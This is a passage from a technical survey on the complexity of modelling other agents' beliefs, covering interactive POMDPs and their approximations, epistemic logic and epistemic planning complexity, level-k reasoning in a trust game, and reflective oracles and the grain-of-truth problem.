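5. **Take account of $i$'s own observation.** A growl on the left with no creak has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Agent $i$ multiplies by these figures and rescales so that the total is 1.

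| Tiger | $j$'s probability for "left" | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 15% | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 85% | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 15% | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent $i$ is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that $j$ thinks so too. In general, the rule is

$$b_i'(s', m_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')\, O_i(s',a_i,a_j,z_i) \sum_{z_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,z_j)\, \tau(m_j,a_j,z_j,m_j')$$

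where $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\tau$ is 1 if $j$'s own update turns model $m_j$ into $m_j'$ and 0 otherwise. Most of the work is in two terms. To get $\Pr(a_j \mid m_j)$, agent $i$ has to solve $j$'s planning problem, and to get $\tau$, it has to carry out $j$'s belief update. If $j$ is itself at level 1 or higher, each of these requires the same two things for $j$'s model of $i$.

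Modeling $j$'s beliefs helps $i$ predict what $j$ will do. A level-0 agent in this game assumes at every step that the other will listen with probability 80% and open each door with probability 10%. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare it with a level-1 agent that starts with no information about $j$'s beliefs, listens once, and hears a growl and no creak. With two steps left, the level-1 agent puts the probability that $j$ will listen again at 96.6%. If it hears a creak, this suggests that $j$ has just moved the tiger and, knowing no more than $i$ about where it went, will not open a door for the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are then enough for $i$ to act on, whatever it believed before. With one step left, the level-1 agent does no better than the level-0 agent, and tracking $j$'s beliefs starts to help only when there are at least three steps.

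### How many planning problems?

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate the total computation by assuming that an agent considers at most $M$ models at each level. A level-1 agent has to solve up to $M$ POMDPs to predict the other agent, and can then solve its own problem as a POMDP too. At level 2, each of the $M$ models requires up to $M$ more, and at level $l$ the total is on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With 10 models per level and three levels, the agent has to solve about 1,000 POMDPs.

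They conclude that solving a finitely nested I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones, just as for POMDPs. They add that the finite-horizon problem is usually PSPACE-complete, because the number of states usually exceeds the number of steps. The hardness part of this claim holds because every POMDP is a level-0 I-POMDP.

Seuken and Zilberstein objected in 2005 that the analysis is correct only if the level is fixed in advance. If $l$ is part of the input and written in binary, $n$ digits can specify a level as high as about $2^n$. The number of POMDPs is then about $M^{2^n}$, which is doubly exponential in $n$. They inferred that the problem is no longer in PSPACE and is "at least EXP-hard". They thought it was probably also hard for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. EXPSPACE contains NEXP, so this would make I-POMDPs at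 least as hard as Dec-POMDPs.

The arithmetic in this objection is correct and shows that the original argument does not cover a variable $l$, but it does not establish the proposed classes. Seuken and Zilberstein call their evaluation preliminary and say that a complete analysis would need a formal reduction, which they do not give. They argue that they see no way to find and check a solution in less than doubly exponential time, but the running time of one method doesn't prove that every method needs as long.

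$M^l$ may overstate the difficulty because it counts a lot of repeated work. If the same 10 models recur throughout each level, a solver can store each model's policy and reuse it, so three levels require about 30 solutions instead of 1,000.

The binary encoding also assumes that a short input can describe a very deep model. If the input instead spells out every level, a million levels need at least a million entries, and the memory-saving search for POMDPs extends to nested models. Whenever the search needs $j$'s next action, it can run a separate search on $j$'s problem, keep the answer and erase the rest. Each level adds only a polynomial amount of memory, so with a short horizon the problem stays in PSPACE, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concluded. The time may still grow exponentially with the number of levels.

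Seuken and Zilberstein also doubted the quality of the solutions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi hoped that finite nesting could get close to optimal behaviour, and cited game theory results on how learning players converge, but left open whether those results apply. Seuken and Zilberstein conjectured that, for every level of nesting, there is some team problem where the finitely nested solution falls short of the best joint policy by an arbitrarily large amount, though they left this as an open question.

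They also questioned the assumption of $M$ models per level. The number of possible models is infinite, so any finite $M$ is a further approximation, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give no bound on the resulting error. Even a small starting set grows. In the tiger game, $j$ can make six observations after listening, so one model of $j$ can become six after one step and 36 after two.

### Keeping the number of models down

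*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) describes three curses that affect I-POMDPs. Two of them, the curses of dimensionality and history, also affect POMDPs. The third is nested reasoning, which makes the other two worse at every level. Most algorithms for I-POMDPs address one or two of the three.

The interactive particle filter of Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduces the computation needed to represent beliefs. It replaces agent $i$'s belief with a sample of $N$ "particles", each consisting of a physical state and a model of $j$. If the model is at level 1 or above, $j$'s belief is itself a sample of $N$ particles. To update the sample, the filter solves the model in each particle, draws an action for $j$ and a next state, and creates a copy of the particle for each observation that $j$ might make. It then weights the copies by the probability of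 both agents' observations, and draws a new sample of $N$ according to the weights. The filter spends most of its computing time on likely models, and the sample stays the same size after each update.

On a desktop computer of the time, a particle filter with 1,000 particles took a third of a second to update a level-1 belief in the tiger game. A method that laid a regular grid over the possible beliefs took 85 seconds for similar accuracy. At level 2, the filter took almost 12 minutes and the grid method took 77. The filter's running time grew by a factor of about 2,100 between the two levels because the number of particles grows as $N^l$, where $l$ is the nesting level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, on the grounds that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the best policy.

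Long horizons are also a problem for the filter. With three actions and six observations, agent $i$ can reach 18 different beliefs after one step and more than 100,000 after four. In the tiger game, the filter alone produced level-1 plans of up to four steps but ran out of memory at five. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz then had the planner consider only a random sample of the observations at each step, which allowed it to produce seven-step plans in under 12 minutes. Sampling helped less in a larger problem with 36 physical states, in which a drone searches for a moving target. The drone had only three possible observations, so most of them ended up in the sample anyway, and a four-step plan took two hours.

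Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could bound the filter's error only at level 1. At deeper levels, $j$'s belief is also approximate, and a tiny error in it can change $j$'s predicted action from the best to the worst.

Another way to save work is to group models of $j$ that lead to the same behaviour. A level-0 agent in the tiger game with one step left opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. For predicting this last action, the infinitely many beliefs $j$ might have fall into three groups, according to whether $j$ opens the left door, opens the right door, or listens. Agent $i$ loses nothing by keeping one model from each group. With more steps left, there are more groups, because two models belong together only if they produce the same plan for all the remaining steps.

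Finding the exact groups requires solving the models first, which grouping was supposed to avoid. *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, by Doshi, Zeng and Chen, instead clusters models with similar beliefs, since these usually lead to the same behaviour, and keeps a fixed number of representatives. Repeating this at every time step prevents the number of models from growing exponentially as $j$ acts and observes. The drawback is that two similar beliefs on either side of a threshold, such as 89% and 91%, may end up in one cluster even though they lead to different actions.

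*Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) represents agent $j$ by a finite-state controller, in which each node prescribes an action and each observation leads to another node. Every belief that $j$ could have corresponds to some node, so agent $i$ only needs to track the physical state and $j$'s current node, rather than list $j$'s possible beliefs. The algorithm starts with a simple controller at each level, then repeatedly evaluates and improves the controllers from level 0 upwards, keeping the number of nodes fixed during each round of improvement.

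This was the first method to get past level 2. The table below gives its results for the tiger game and a maintenance problem, in which two agents operate a machine with parts that can fail.

| Level | Tiger: time | Tiger: average reward | Maintenance: time | Maintenance: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 s | 11.34 | 15 s | 20.22 |
| 2 | 1,109 s | 12.48 | 39 s | 20.55 |
| 3 | 3,533 s | 13.00 | 117 s | 21.28 |
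| 4 | 3,232 s | 13.22 | 157 s | 21.36 |

The best earlier method, which planned for a selection of reachable beliefs, needed 2,000 seconds for level 1 of the tiger game and earned a reward of only 5.34. According to Sonu and Doshi, the number of models still grows exponentially with the level, but from a much smaller base. The measured times grew more slowly, and level 4 took no longer than level 3 in the tiger game. Each extra level in that game added less reward than the one before.

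Large problems were still hard to solve. Sonu and Doshi solved a drone problem with 81 physical states and a money-laundering problem with 99, but only at level 1, because level 2 would have taken well over their two-hour limit. The method can also get stuck at a controller that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

### Assuming that the other agent sees everything

Hoang and Low reduced the computation each level requires by leaving out beliefs about beliefs. Their framework, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that $j$ sees the full state and believes that $i$ does too. Agent $j$'s problem is then an MDP, so $j$'s action depends only on the state. At level 0, each agent expects the other to act at random. At higher levels, it expects the other to follow a mixture of the policies from all lower levels.

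A computer can solve the levels one at a time and reuse the results. With $k$ levels, a horizon of $h$ steps and $|S|$ states, the time is on the order of $k h |S|^2$, so each extra level adds a fixed amount of work instead of multiplying it. Agent $i$, who doesn't see the full state, then solves a single POMDP with the predictions for $j$ built in. Standard POMDP approximations work here, and they also limit the extra computation a longer horizon requires.

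Hoang and Low compared I-POMDP Lite with a conventional I-POMDP method in a competitive two-player game with 10 states, three actions and eight observations. The conventional method took about three minutes to plan two steps ahead and ran out of memory at three steps. I-POMDP Lite planned ten steps ahead in 24 seconds. In a larger game with 100 states, I-POMDP Lite planned 100 steps ahead in about six and a half hours, while the conventional method could not finish a two-step plan in 12 hours.

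I-POMDP Lite also scored higher than the conventional player. Against an opponent who saw the full state, it won 24.67 on average, while the conventional player lost 37.88. This is unsurprising, because the opponent behaved exactly as I-POMDP Lite assumes. The other test is more informative, because the opponent saw only part of the state and fitted the conventional player's assumptions. I-POMDP Lite still won more on average, 17.43 compared with 13.33. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to its longer planning horizon, but it averaged 15.22 even when it planned only one step ahead. The margin of error for that result overlaps with the conventional player's, so tracking the opponent's beliefs appears to have gained little in this game, at least with the solver they used.

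Hoang and Low prove that the loss from mispredicting $j$ is at most proportional to the size of the error. They also show that assuming $j$ sees everything is nearly harmless when $j$ is already almost certain of the state and has accurate sensors and predictable actions. These conditions fail in the tiger game. An agent who sees everything would go straight for the treasure without listening, so I-POMDP Lite would predict that $j$ opens a door at the first step, when $j$ would actually listen. The method needs less computation because it ignores $j$'s uncertainty, and it works poorly when that uncertainty is what $i$ most needs to predict.

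### A thousand agents

The number of joint actions and combinations of models grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) reports that earlier I-POMDP methods had handled at most five agents in total.

In one example, a police force sends troops to three protest sites. What happens at a site depends on how many peaceful and disruptive protestors are there, not on who they are, so the planner can replace the list of everyone's actions with a count for each action and type of protestor. If 1,000 protestors of one type have three options each, there are $3^{1000}$ possible lists, a number with 478 digits, but only 501,501 possible sets of counts. When predicting what happens at one site, the planner can also ignore some counts, such as the number of people moving between the other two.

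The method also stores beliefs about each protestor separately, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of protestors. This assumes that the protestors' models are independent given the state, which rules out a belief such as "these 50 people are following the same secret plan".

Sonu and colleagues combined these reductions in computation with a random selection of observations to plan for a population of more than 1,000 agents in about six hours. But their planner models the protestors as finite-state machines, which have no beliefs about the police. The method does not reduce the computation needed to reason deeply about any one agent.

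## Is the depth of nested belief what makes reasoning hard?

In an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), each extra level of nesting can multiply the number of planning problems an agent has to solve. Nesting therefore looks like the source of the difficulty, and *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) reports that cognitive scientists often suspect the same of theory of mind in people. This is hard to test in an I-POMDP because each new level also adds beliefs, models and another round of planning. Epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about who knows what, lets researchers vary the depth alone.

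### What two agents know about a recipe

In epistemic logic, $K_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$ is true. In the kitchen, let $s$ stand for "the person wants soup", $P$ for the person and $R$ for the robot. Then

$$K_P \neg K_R\, s$$

means that she knows that the robot doesn't know she wants soup. The sentence has depth 2, because one $K$ lies inside another. Logicians count every $K$, so a belief about the recipe itself has depth 1 here, although it has depth 0 in the planning models.

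To check whether such a sentence is true, one lists the possible worlds and notes which ones each agent can't rule out. $K_i\varphi$ is true in a world if $\varphi$ is true in every world that $i$ considers possible there. The kitchen example starts with two worlds, one for each recipe. The person can tell them apart and the robot can't, so $K_R\,s$ is false in both worlds and $K_P \neg K_R\,s$ is true in both.

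A computer can work through a sentence from the inside out, marking the worlds where each part is true. Each additional $K$ requires one more pass through the worlds, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the sentence at any nesting depth.

### Deciding whether a sentence could be true

Satisfiability, the task of deciding whether a sentence could be true in any situation, is harder. For example, "the robot knows she wants soup, and she knows the robot doesn't know this" can't be true, because nobody can know something false.

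Halpern and Moses (1992) showed that satisfiability in S5, the standard logic of knowledge, is NP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for two or more. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows what it knows and what it doesn't know. With one agent, nesting adds nothing, since "I know that I know" means the same as "I know". Halpern and Rego, in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, trace the lower complexity of the one-agent case to negative introspection, the assumption that agents know what they don't know.

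With two agents, sentences that alternate between them don't collapse in this way. A fairly short sentence can require two different possibilities at each of 30 steps, so any model of it has more than a billion worlds. An algorithm can still explore one branch at a time, as in a POMDP, so polynomial memory is enough.

Limiting the depth does help here. Halpern showed in 1995 that satisfiability becomes NP-complete when depth is fixed for nearly all the standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S5 with many agents. A sentence of length $n$ and depth $d$ then needs at most about $n^d$ worlds, few enough to write down and check. The exception is S4, which lacks negative introspection. In S4, whatever an agent knows in one world it also knows in every world it considers possible, so even a shallow sentence can constrain a very long chain of worlds.

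If the number of basic facts is fixed as well, the time becomes linear in the length of the sentence. But this hides an enormous constant, which Achilleos, Lampis and Mitsou, in *Parameterized Modal Satisfiability*, describe as a tower of exponentials. A counting argument from Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, gives an idea of its size. With $m$ facts and $a$ agents, sentences of depth up to $d$ can distinguish at most $N_d$ situations, where

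$$N_0 = 2^m, \qquad N_d = 2^{\,m + a N_{d-1}}$$

For one fact and two agents, this gives 2 situations at depth 0, 32 at depth 1, and about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ at depth 2. At depth 3, the number has more than $10^{19}$ digits.

### Measuring one part of the input at a time

Parameterized complexity is a way to find out which part of an input is responsible for the running time. It measures time by the input's length $n$ and by a second number $k$, the parameter, which describes some feature of the input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time

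$$f(k) \cdot p(n)$$

where $p$ is a polynomial and $f$ can be any computable function. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, an algorithm that takes $2^k n$ steps needs about a million. One that takes $n^k$ steps needs $10^{30}$, and it doesn't meet the definition because $n$ and $k$ can't be separated.

Van de Pol and colleagues (2018) illustrate the idea with a travelling salesperson who wants a short round trip through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard in general but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. It stays manageable if only a few cities lie inside the outer ring, so the number of inner cities is a useful parameter.

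### Keeping track of beliefs as things happen

*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) uses a task that resembles a psychology experiment. An observer knows the initial situation, watches a series of actions, and must say whether some statement about the agents' beliefs is now true. The formalism is dynamic epistemic logic, which represents an action as a set of events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition, and some agents may be unable to tell certain events apart. Updating the model pairs every world with every event whose precondition holds there, so an action with two events can double the number of worlds.

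This problem is PSPACE-complete, and it is already NP-hard for statements of depth 1, which involve no beliefs about beliefs. An example with 30 yes-or-no facts and a list of conditions on them shows why. One action for each fact splits every world into two, one where the fact is true and one where it is false. One further action for each condition updates a marker, which ends up true only in worlds that meet all the conditions. Deciding whether an agent considers a marked world possible then means finding out whether any of about a billion combinations meets all the conditions.

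The same work considers seven parameters: the number of agents, facts and updates, the number of events per action, the size of the preconditions, and the size and depth of the statement. In the table below, every parameter not listed in the left-hand column stays small.

| What may grow | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Updates and facts | No, unless P = NP |
| Updates and agents | No, unless P = NP |
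| Updates and precondition size | No, unless P = NP |
| Events per action and facts | Probably not |
| Events per action and precondition size | Probably not |
| Events per action, agents and statement size | Probably not |
| Anything except updates and events per action | Yes |

The statement's depth stays small in each of the first six rows, so limiting depth alone doesn't make the problem tractable. In the last row, depth is unlimited. With at most $e$ events per action and $u$ updates, the final model has at most $e^u$ times as many worlds as the initial one, and checking a statement in it takes polynomial time at any depth.

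It isn't clear how small these two numbers are in everyday life. According to the 2016 work, a formal treatment of false-belief tests, in which children predict what a mistaken person will do, needed at most four events per action. With five actions of four events each, the model can grow by a factor of 1,024, and with 20 it can grow by a factor of about a trillion.

Deep nesting doesn't always require a large model, either. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) gives the example of two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. After one delivery, the second general knows the plan. After the reply arrives, the first knows that the second knows, and each further delivery adds a level. After $n$ deliveries, the generals' knowledge is nested $n$ levels deep, but the model has only $n +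 2$ worlds.

The depth of nested belief can matter when actions contain many events, so the 2018 article's conclusion that the order of belief "is not a source of intractability" is too strong. Bolander and Lequen settled the 14 combinations of parameters that the earlier analysis had left open, and found two of them tractable. As Bolander and colleagues describe the result, the problem stays tractable as the number of events per action grows, provided that the numbers of agents, facts and updates and the depths of the preconditions and the statement all stay small. Dropping any of these limits, including the one on the statement's depth, makes the problem intractable.

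### Planning what others will know

Updating beliefs is easier than choosing actions to change them. Epistemic planning is the problem of deciding whether some sequence of actions leads to a given state of knowledge, such as one where the robot knows the recipe and the person knows that it does. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that this problem is undecidable in general. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) explains that it is undecidable even with only two agents and actions that change only what the agents know.

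*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves that planning is still undecidable when preconditions have depth at most 1 and actions never change the facts, so preconditions of unlimited depth are not needed for undecidability. The proof translates a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general into a planning problem. The puzzle has several kinds of card, each with one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to lay cards in a row, reusing them as needed, so that both halves spell the same string. For example, if one card has 1 above 10 and another has 01 above 1, laying them side by side in that order spells 101 on both halves.

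In the planning version, each action in the first stage adds a card by lengthening two chains of possible worlds, one for each half of the card. In the second stage, each action removes a matching symbol from the end of each chain. A plan succeeds if it erases both chains. The preconditions depend only on worlds at most one step away, but the chains can grow to any length, providing unlimited memory.

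The table shows how restrictions on the actions affect the problem.

| Actions allowed | Complexity of planning |
|---|---|
| Preconditions of depth 1, no changes to facts | Undecidable |
| Preconditions and effects that mention only facts | Decidable |
| Preconditions that mention only facts, no changes to facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Certain simple types, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |

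Planning is decidable at depth 0 but becomes undecidable at depth 1, as soon as actions can depend on beliefs at all. Achilleos suggests that depth is "not the right measure" of hardness here, and points out that limiting the length of plans makes the problem decidable. So does requiring that no two preconditions of an action can hold at once, which stops the models from growing without end.

Bolander and colleagues instead limited the planner's reasoning, so that it ignores differences between situations that appear only in beliefs deeper than $b$. Greater depth then requires more time in the worst case, because the planner may have to visit every situation it can distinguish. The running time is exponential for $b = 0$, doubly exponential for $b = 1$, and so on. The depth a planner needs also depends on the length of the plan. If the plan has 10 actions with preconditions of depth 1, and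 the goal has depth 2, the planner may need $b = 12$ to be sure of finding the plan.

Many tasks need much less. In one test, an agent had to turn on a set of switches, each in front of a different witness. The actions affected what the witnesses believed, but the goal concerned only the switches, so the depth-limited planner could ignore beliefs. It solved the task with eight switches in 16 seconds, while a standard planner took five minutes. With nine switches, it took three minutes, and the standard planner failed to finish within 30 minutes.

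### Solving each level once

The results from logic don't directly show how much work a level adds in an I-POMDP, where an agent also has to predict the other's choices. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, found that running time can grow only linearly with the level, as in I-POMDP Lite, even when the players learn about each other. They modelled a 10-round game in which an investor receives 20 units of money each round and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. Neither player knows how guilty the other feels about coming out ahead, and the model allows three levels of guilt.

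A level-$k$ player assumes that the partner reasons at level $k-1$. The algorithm works upwards as follows.

1. **Fix the bottom level.** A player below level 0 considers only immediate payoffs and doesn't learn.
2. **Solve level 0.** For every history of moves within the planning horizon, the algorithm works backwards from the last round. It calculates the value of each action against the bottom-level partner, turns the values into choice probabilities, and stores them for each level of guilt.
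3. **Solve level 1 by looking up level 0.** The partner's likely replies are already in the table, so the algorithm only has to calculate the level-1 player's own choices and store those.
4. **Continue upwards.** A level-4 investor needs the table for a level-3 trustee, which in turn uses the one for a level-2 investor, and so on.

At each level, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$Q_k(h,a) = \sum_g b(g \mid h) \sum_o \pi_{k-1,g}(o \mid h,a)\,\big[r(a,o) + V_k(h,a,o)\big]$$

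Here $b(g \mid h)$ is the probability that the partner has guilt $g$, $\pi_{k-1,g}(o \mid h,a)$ is the stored probability of reply $o$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $V_k$ is the value of the remaining rounds.

Reuse works because the environment has no hidden events. Both players see every move and start from fixed beliefs, so the history determines what each believes about the other's guilt, and one entry per history and level of guilt is enough. In the tiger game, by contrast, each agent hears growls that the other doesn't, so the other doesn't know which entry to look up.

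Hula and colleagues simulated games between an investor and a trustee, and found that time and memory grew linearly with the level of nested belief but exponentially with the planning horizon. With both players planning four steps ahead, a complete game between a level-4 investor and a level-3 trustee took under two minutes to simulate and used 0.8 gigabytes for its tables. Each round has 21 possible outcomes, so there are 194,481 histories over four rounds and 1.8 billion over seven. They consider the method practical only up to four steps. They also warn that combining it with approximate search could lose some of the advantage, because a higher-level player may reach histories that the search skipped at a lower level.

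### When a level adds work and when it multiplies it

The kitchen without a screen meets the same condition if both the person and the robot know what the robot believes at the start. Each step has 16 possible pairs of actions, so there are 65,536 histories of four steps. Each extra level requires another table of about the same size. Tables that describe the person have separate entries for the two recipes, and adding recipes would lengthen the tables proportionally. If the tables were not reused, each level would multiply the work by the number of possible models, as in the $M^l$ estimate for I-POMDPs.

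With the screen in place, the number of histories the person might have seen can grow exponentially even if the robot reasons at a low level, much as repeated events enlarge the models in dynamic epistemic logic. Hidden information and long interactions can therefore make the problem hard without deep nesting. Depth adds a separate difficulty when a planner must distinguish situations by what agents believe about each other's beliefs.

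## Can an agent model another agent as complex as itself?

The nested models described so far all have a bottom level. An I-POMDP agent at level 3 models the other agent only up to level 2, so it always treats the other as simpler than itself. If both agents are at level 3, each underestimates the other, and moving both up to level 4 doesn't fix this. Each added level takes more time and memory, but two equal agents would need infinitely many levels to model each other correctly. It isn't obvious that any program could do this, however long it ran.

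### Two programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with a game called matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. The first runs a copy of the second to find out what it will choose. That copy runs a copy of the first, which runs another copy of the second, and so on, so neither program ever makes a choice.

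Even a cleverer method than simulation wouldn't let both programs predict each other correctly. If the first is going to choose heads and the second predicts this, the second will choose tails. But if the first predicts that, it will choose tails as well. Whatever pair of choices they make, one program would have chosen differently if it had predicted the other correctly.

If both players win when their choices match, the contradiction disappears, because both choosing heads and both choosing tails are consistent outcomes. But programs that simulate each other still run forever, so a shared goal doesn't remove the circularity.

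Theorists often study problems that no program can solve by imagining an oracle, a device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. A halting oracle answers whether an ordinary program will ever stop. A program with access to this oracle could predict any ordinary program. But in matching pennies the opponent would have the oracle too, and Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a halting oracle can't in general predict programs that use one.

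Game theory usually deals with matching pennies by letting the players randomize. The only Nash equilibrium is for each to choose heads with probability 1/2. This equilibrium is stable, but its existence doesn't explain how two programs could reach it by reasoning about each other.

### A grain of truth

The players might instead learn to predict each other over many rounds. Suppose a learner has a list of policies that the other player might be following, and gives each policy $\pi$ a prior probability $w_\pi$. Its probability for a sequence $h$ of the other player's moves is then

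$$\xi(h) = \sum_\pi w_\pi\, \pi(h) \;\ge\; w_{\pi^*}\, \pi^*(h)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy the other player is really following. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi^*(h)}{\xi(h)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_{\pi^*}}$$

The left-hand side measures how much worse the learner's predictions have been than those of someone who knew the true policy. If the true policy had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the total is at most about 10 bits, however long the game lasts. Each time the learner gives a probability of 50% to a move that was certain, it adds one bit to the total, so this can happen only about ten times.

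Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the players in an infinitely repeated game learn like this, their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching policy. The players must know their own payoffs, see every move, and choose a best response to their beliefs. Each must also give positive probability to the policies the others actually follow, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

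This last condition is hard to meet because the other agents are choosing best responses too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting grain-of-truth problem, which is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

A small class of policies can contain a best response to every belief about which of its members the other player is using. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever form such a class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the class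 loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After both players have defected, for instance, the best response can be to cooperate once in case the other player is copying, and no policy in the class does this.

No computable learner can predict every computable policy, because someone could write an opponent that runs the learner and always makes the move to which the learner assigns lower probability. A learner that predicts all computable policies must therefore be more powerful than any of them. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), adding a deterministic oracle doesn't remove the problem, because the best predictor of programs that use the oracle needs more than the oracle provides.

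### The impossibility results

Nachbar and Zame showed in 1996 that in many repeated games with discounted rewards, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. A program may therefore be unable to respond optimally even to a known opponent. Because discounting makes distant rewards negligible, the program can calculate the value of each action as precisely as one likes. But if two actions are equally good, no finite precision can establish that they are, and a program that keeps calculating until it finds a difference will never stop. A program that stops early may sometimes choose the worse action, but only by a small margin, so a nearly best response is still computable.

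Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 concern learning and allow for nearly best responses. They apply to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can secure more by choosing after the other player than before. Matching pennies is one such game. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize the results, no class of policies can have all four of these properties:

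- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Simple changes to a policy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, give another policy in the class.
- For every randomizing policy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose every action has at least some fixed probability under the randomizing policy.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see for a deterministic player in matching pennies. Swapping heads and tails where necessary turns its policy into an opponent that beats it in every round. This opponent is in the class, so the player should learn to predict it, and could then win every round. But the player loses every round, so its policy isn't close to a best response. The third property extends this argument to players that randomize.

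### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the circularity with a reflective oracle. A query consists of a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program $M$ may itself use the same oracle. For programs that always stop with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

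When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

Letting the oracle randomize its answers to borderline queries prevents a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, then $1-q$ is below 1/2, so the oracle should always answer 0, which contradicts $q > 1/2$. If $q$ is below 1/2, the oracle should always answer 1, which is also a contradiction. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the query is borderline and the oracle may answer it with a coin flip.

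The proof that a reflective oracle exists applies the same idea to every query at once. It considers tables that list the probability of each answer and of each program's output. For any such table, the rules determine which tables would be correct if the programs used it. Because every probability is acceptable at the threshold, a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table is correct when the programs use it. Without this exception, the correct answer would jump between 0 and 1 at the threshold, and there might be no such table.

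In matching pennies, each player can now choose with a single query. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability $q$. The first player wants to match, so it queries whether $q$ is greater than 1/2. The second player queries whether the first chooses tails with probability greater than 1/2. Each player chooses heads if the answer to its query is 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, then by the same reasoning $q$ would be 1. So $q$ must be 1/2, and so must the first player's probability of heads.

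Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The players' randomness comes from the oracle's borderline answers; their own coin flips would not be enough. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that ordinary randomization doesn't make it possible to predict every opponent's next move exactly, and that reflective oracles change the model of computation.

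### Solving the grain-of-truth problem

Leike and colleagues consider the class of all policies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every computable policy. A learner can find the probability of another player's next move by varying the threshold $p$, and ten queries narrow it to an interval of width 1/1,024. It can also compare two actions with one query. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer without harm. Both the learner's predictions and its best response therefore stay within the class.

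This class lacks the third of Nachbar's properties, as the following example shows. All the programs that use the oracle can be numbered, and a policy can query in round $t$ what program $t$ would do and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is program $t$ for some $t$, so in round $t$ it takes an action that the example policy never takes in that round.

Foster and Young raised a different objection in 2001. If each payoff in matching pennies changes by a small random real number, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the argument fails in their setting anyway, because a learner's beliefs cover programs that sometimes never produce an output, and the oracle determines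 the missing outputs. This gives the oracle enough influence over the learner's predictions to make two actions exactly equal in value. Their convergence result covers every computable repeated game, so it still holds after a small computable change to the payoffs.

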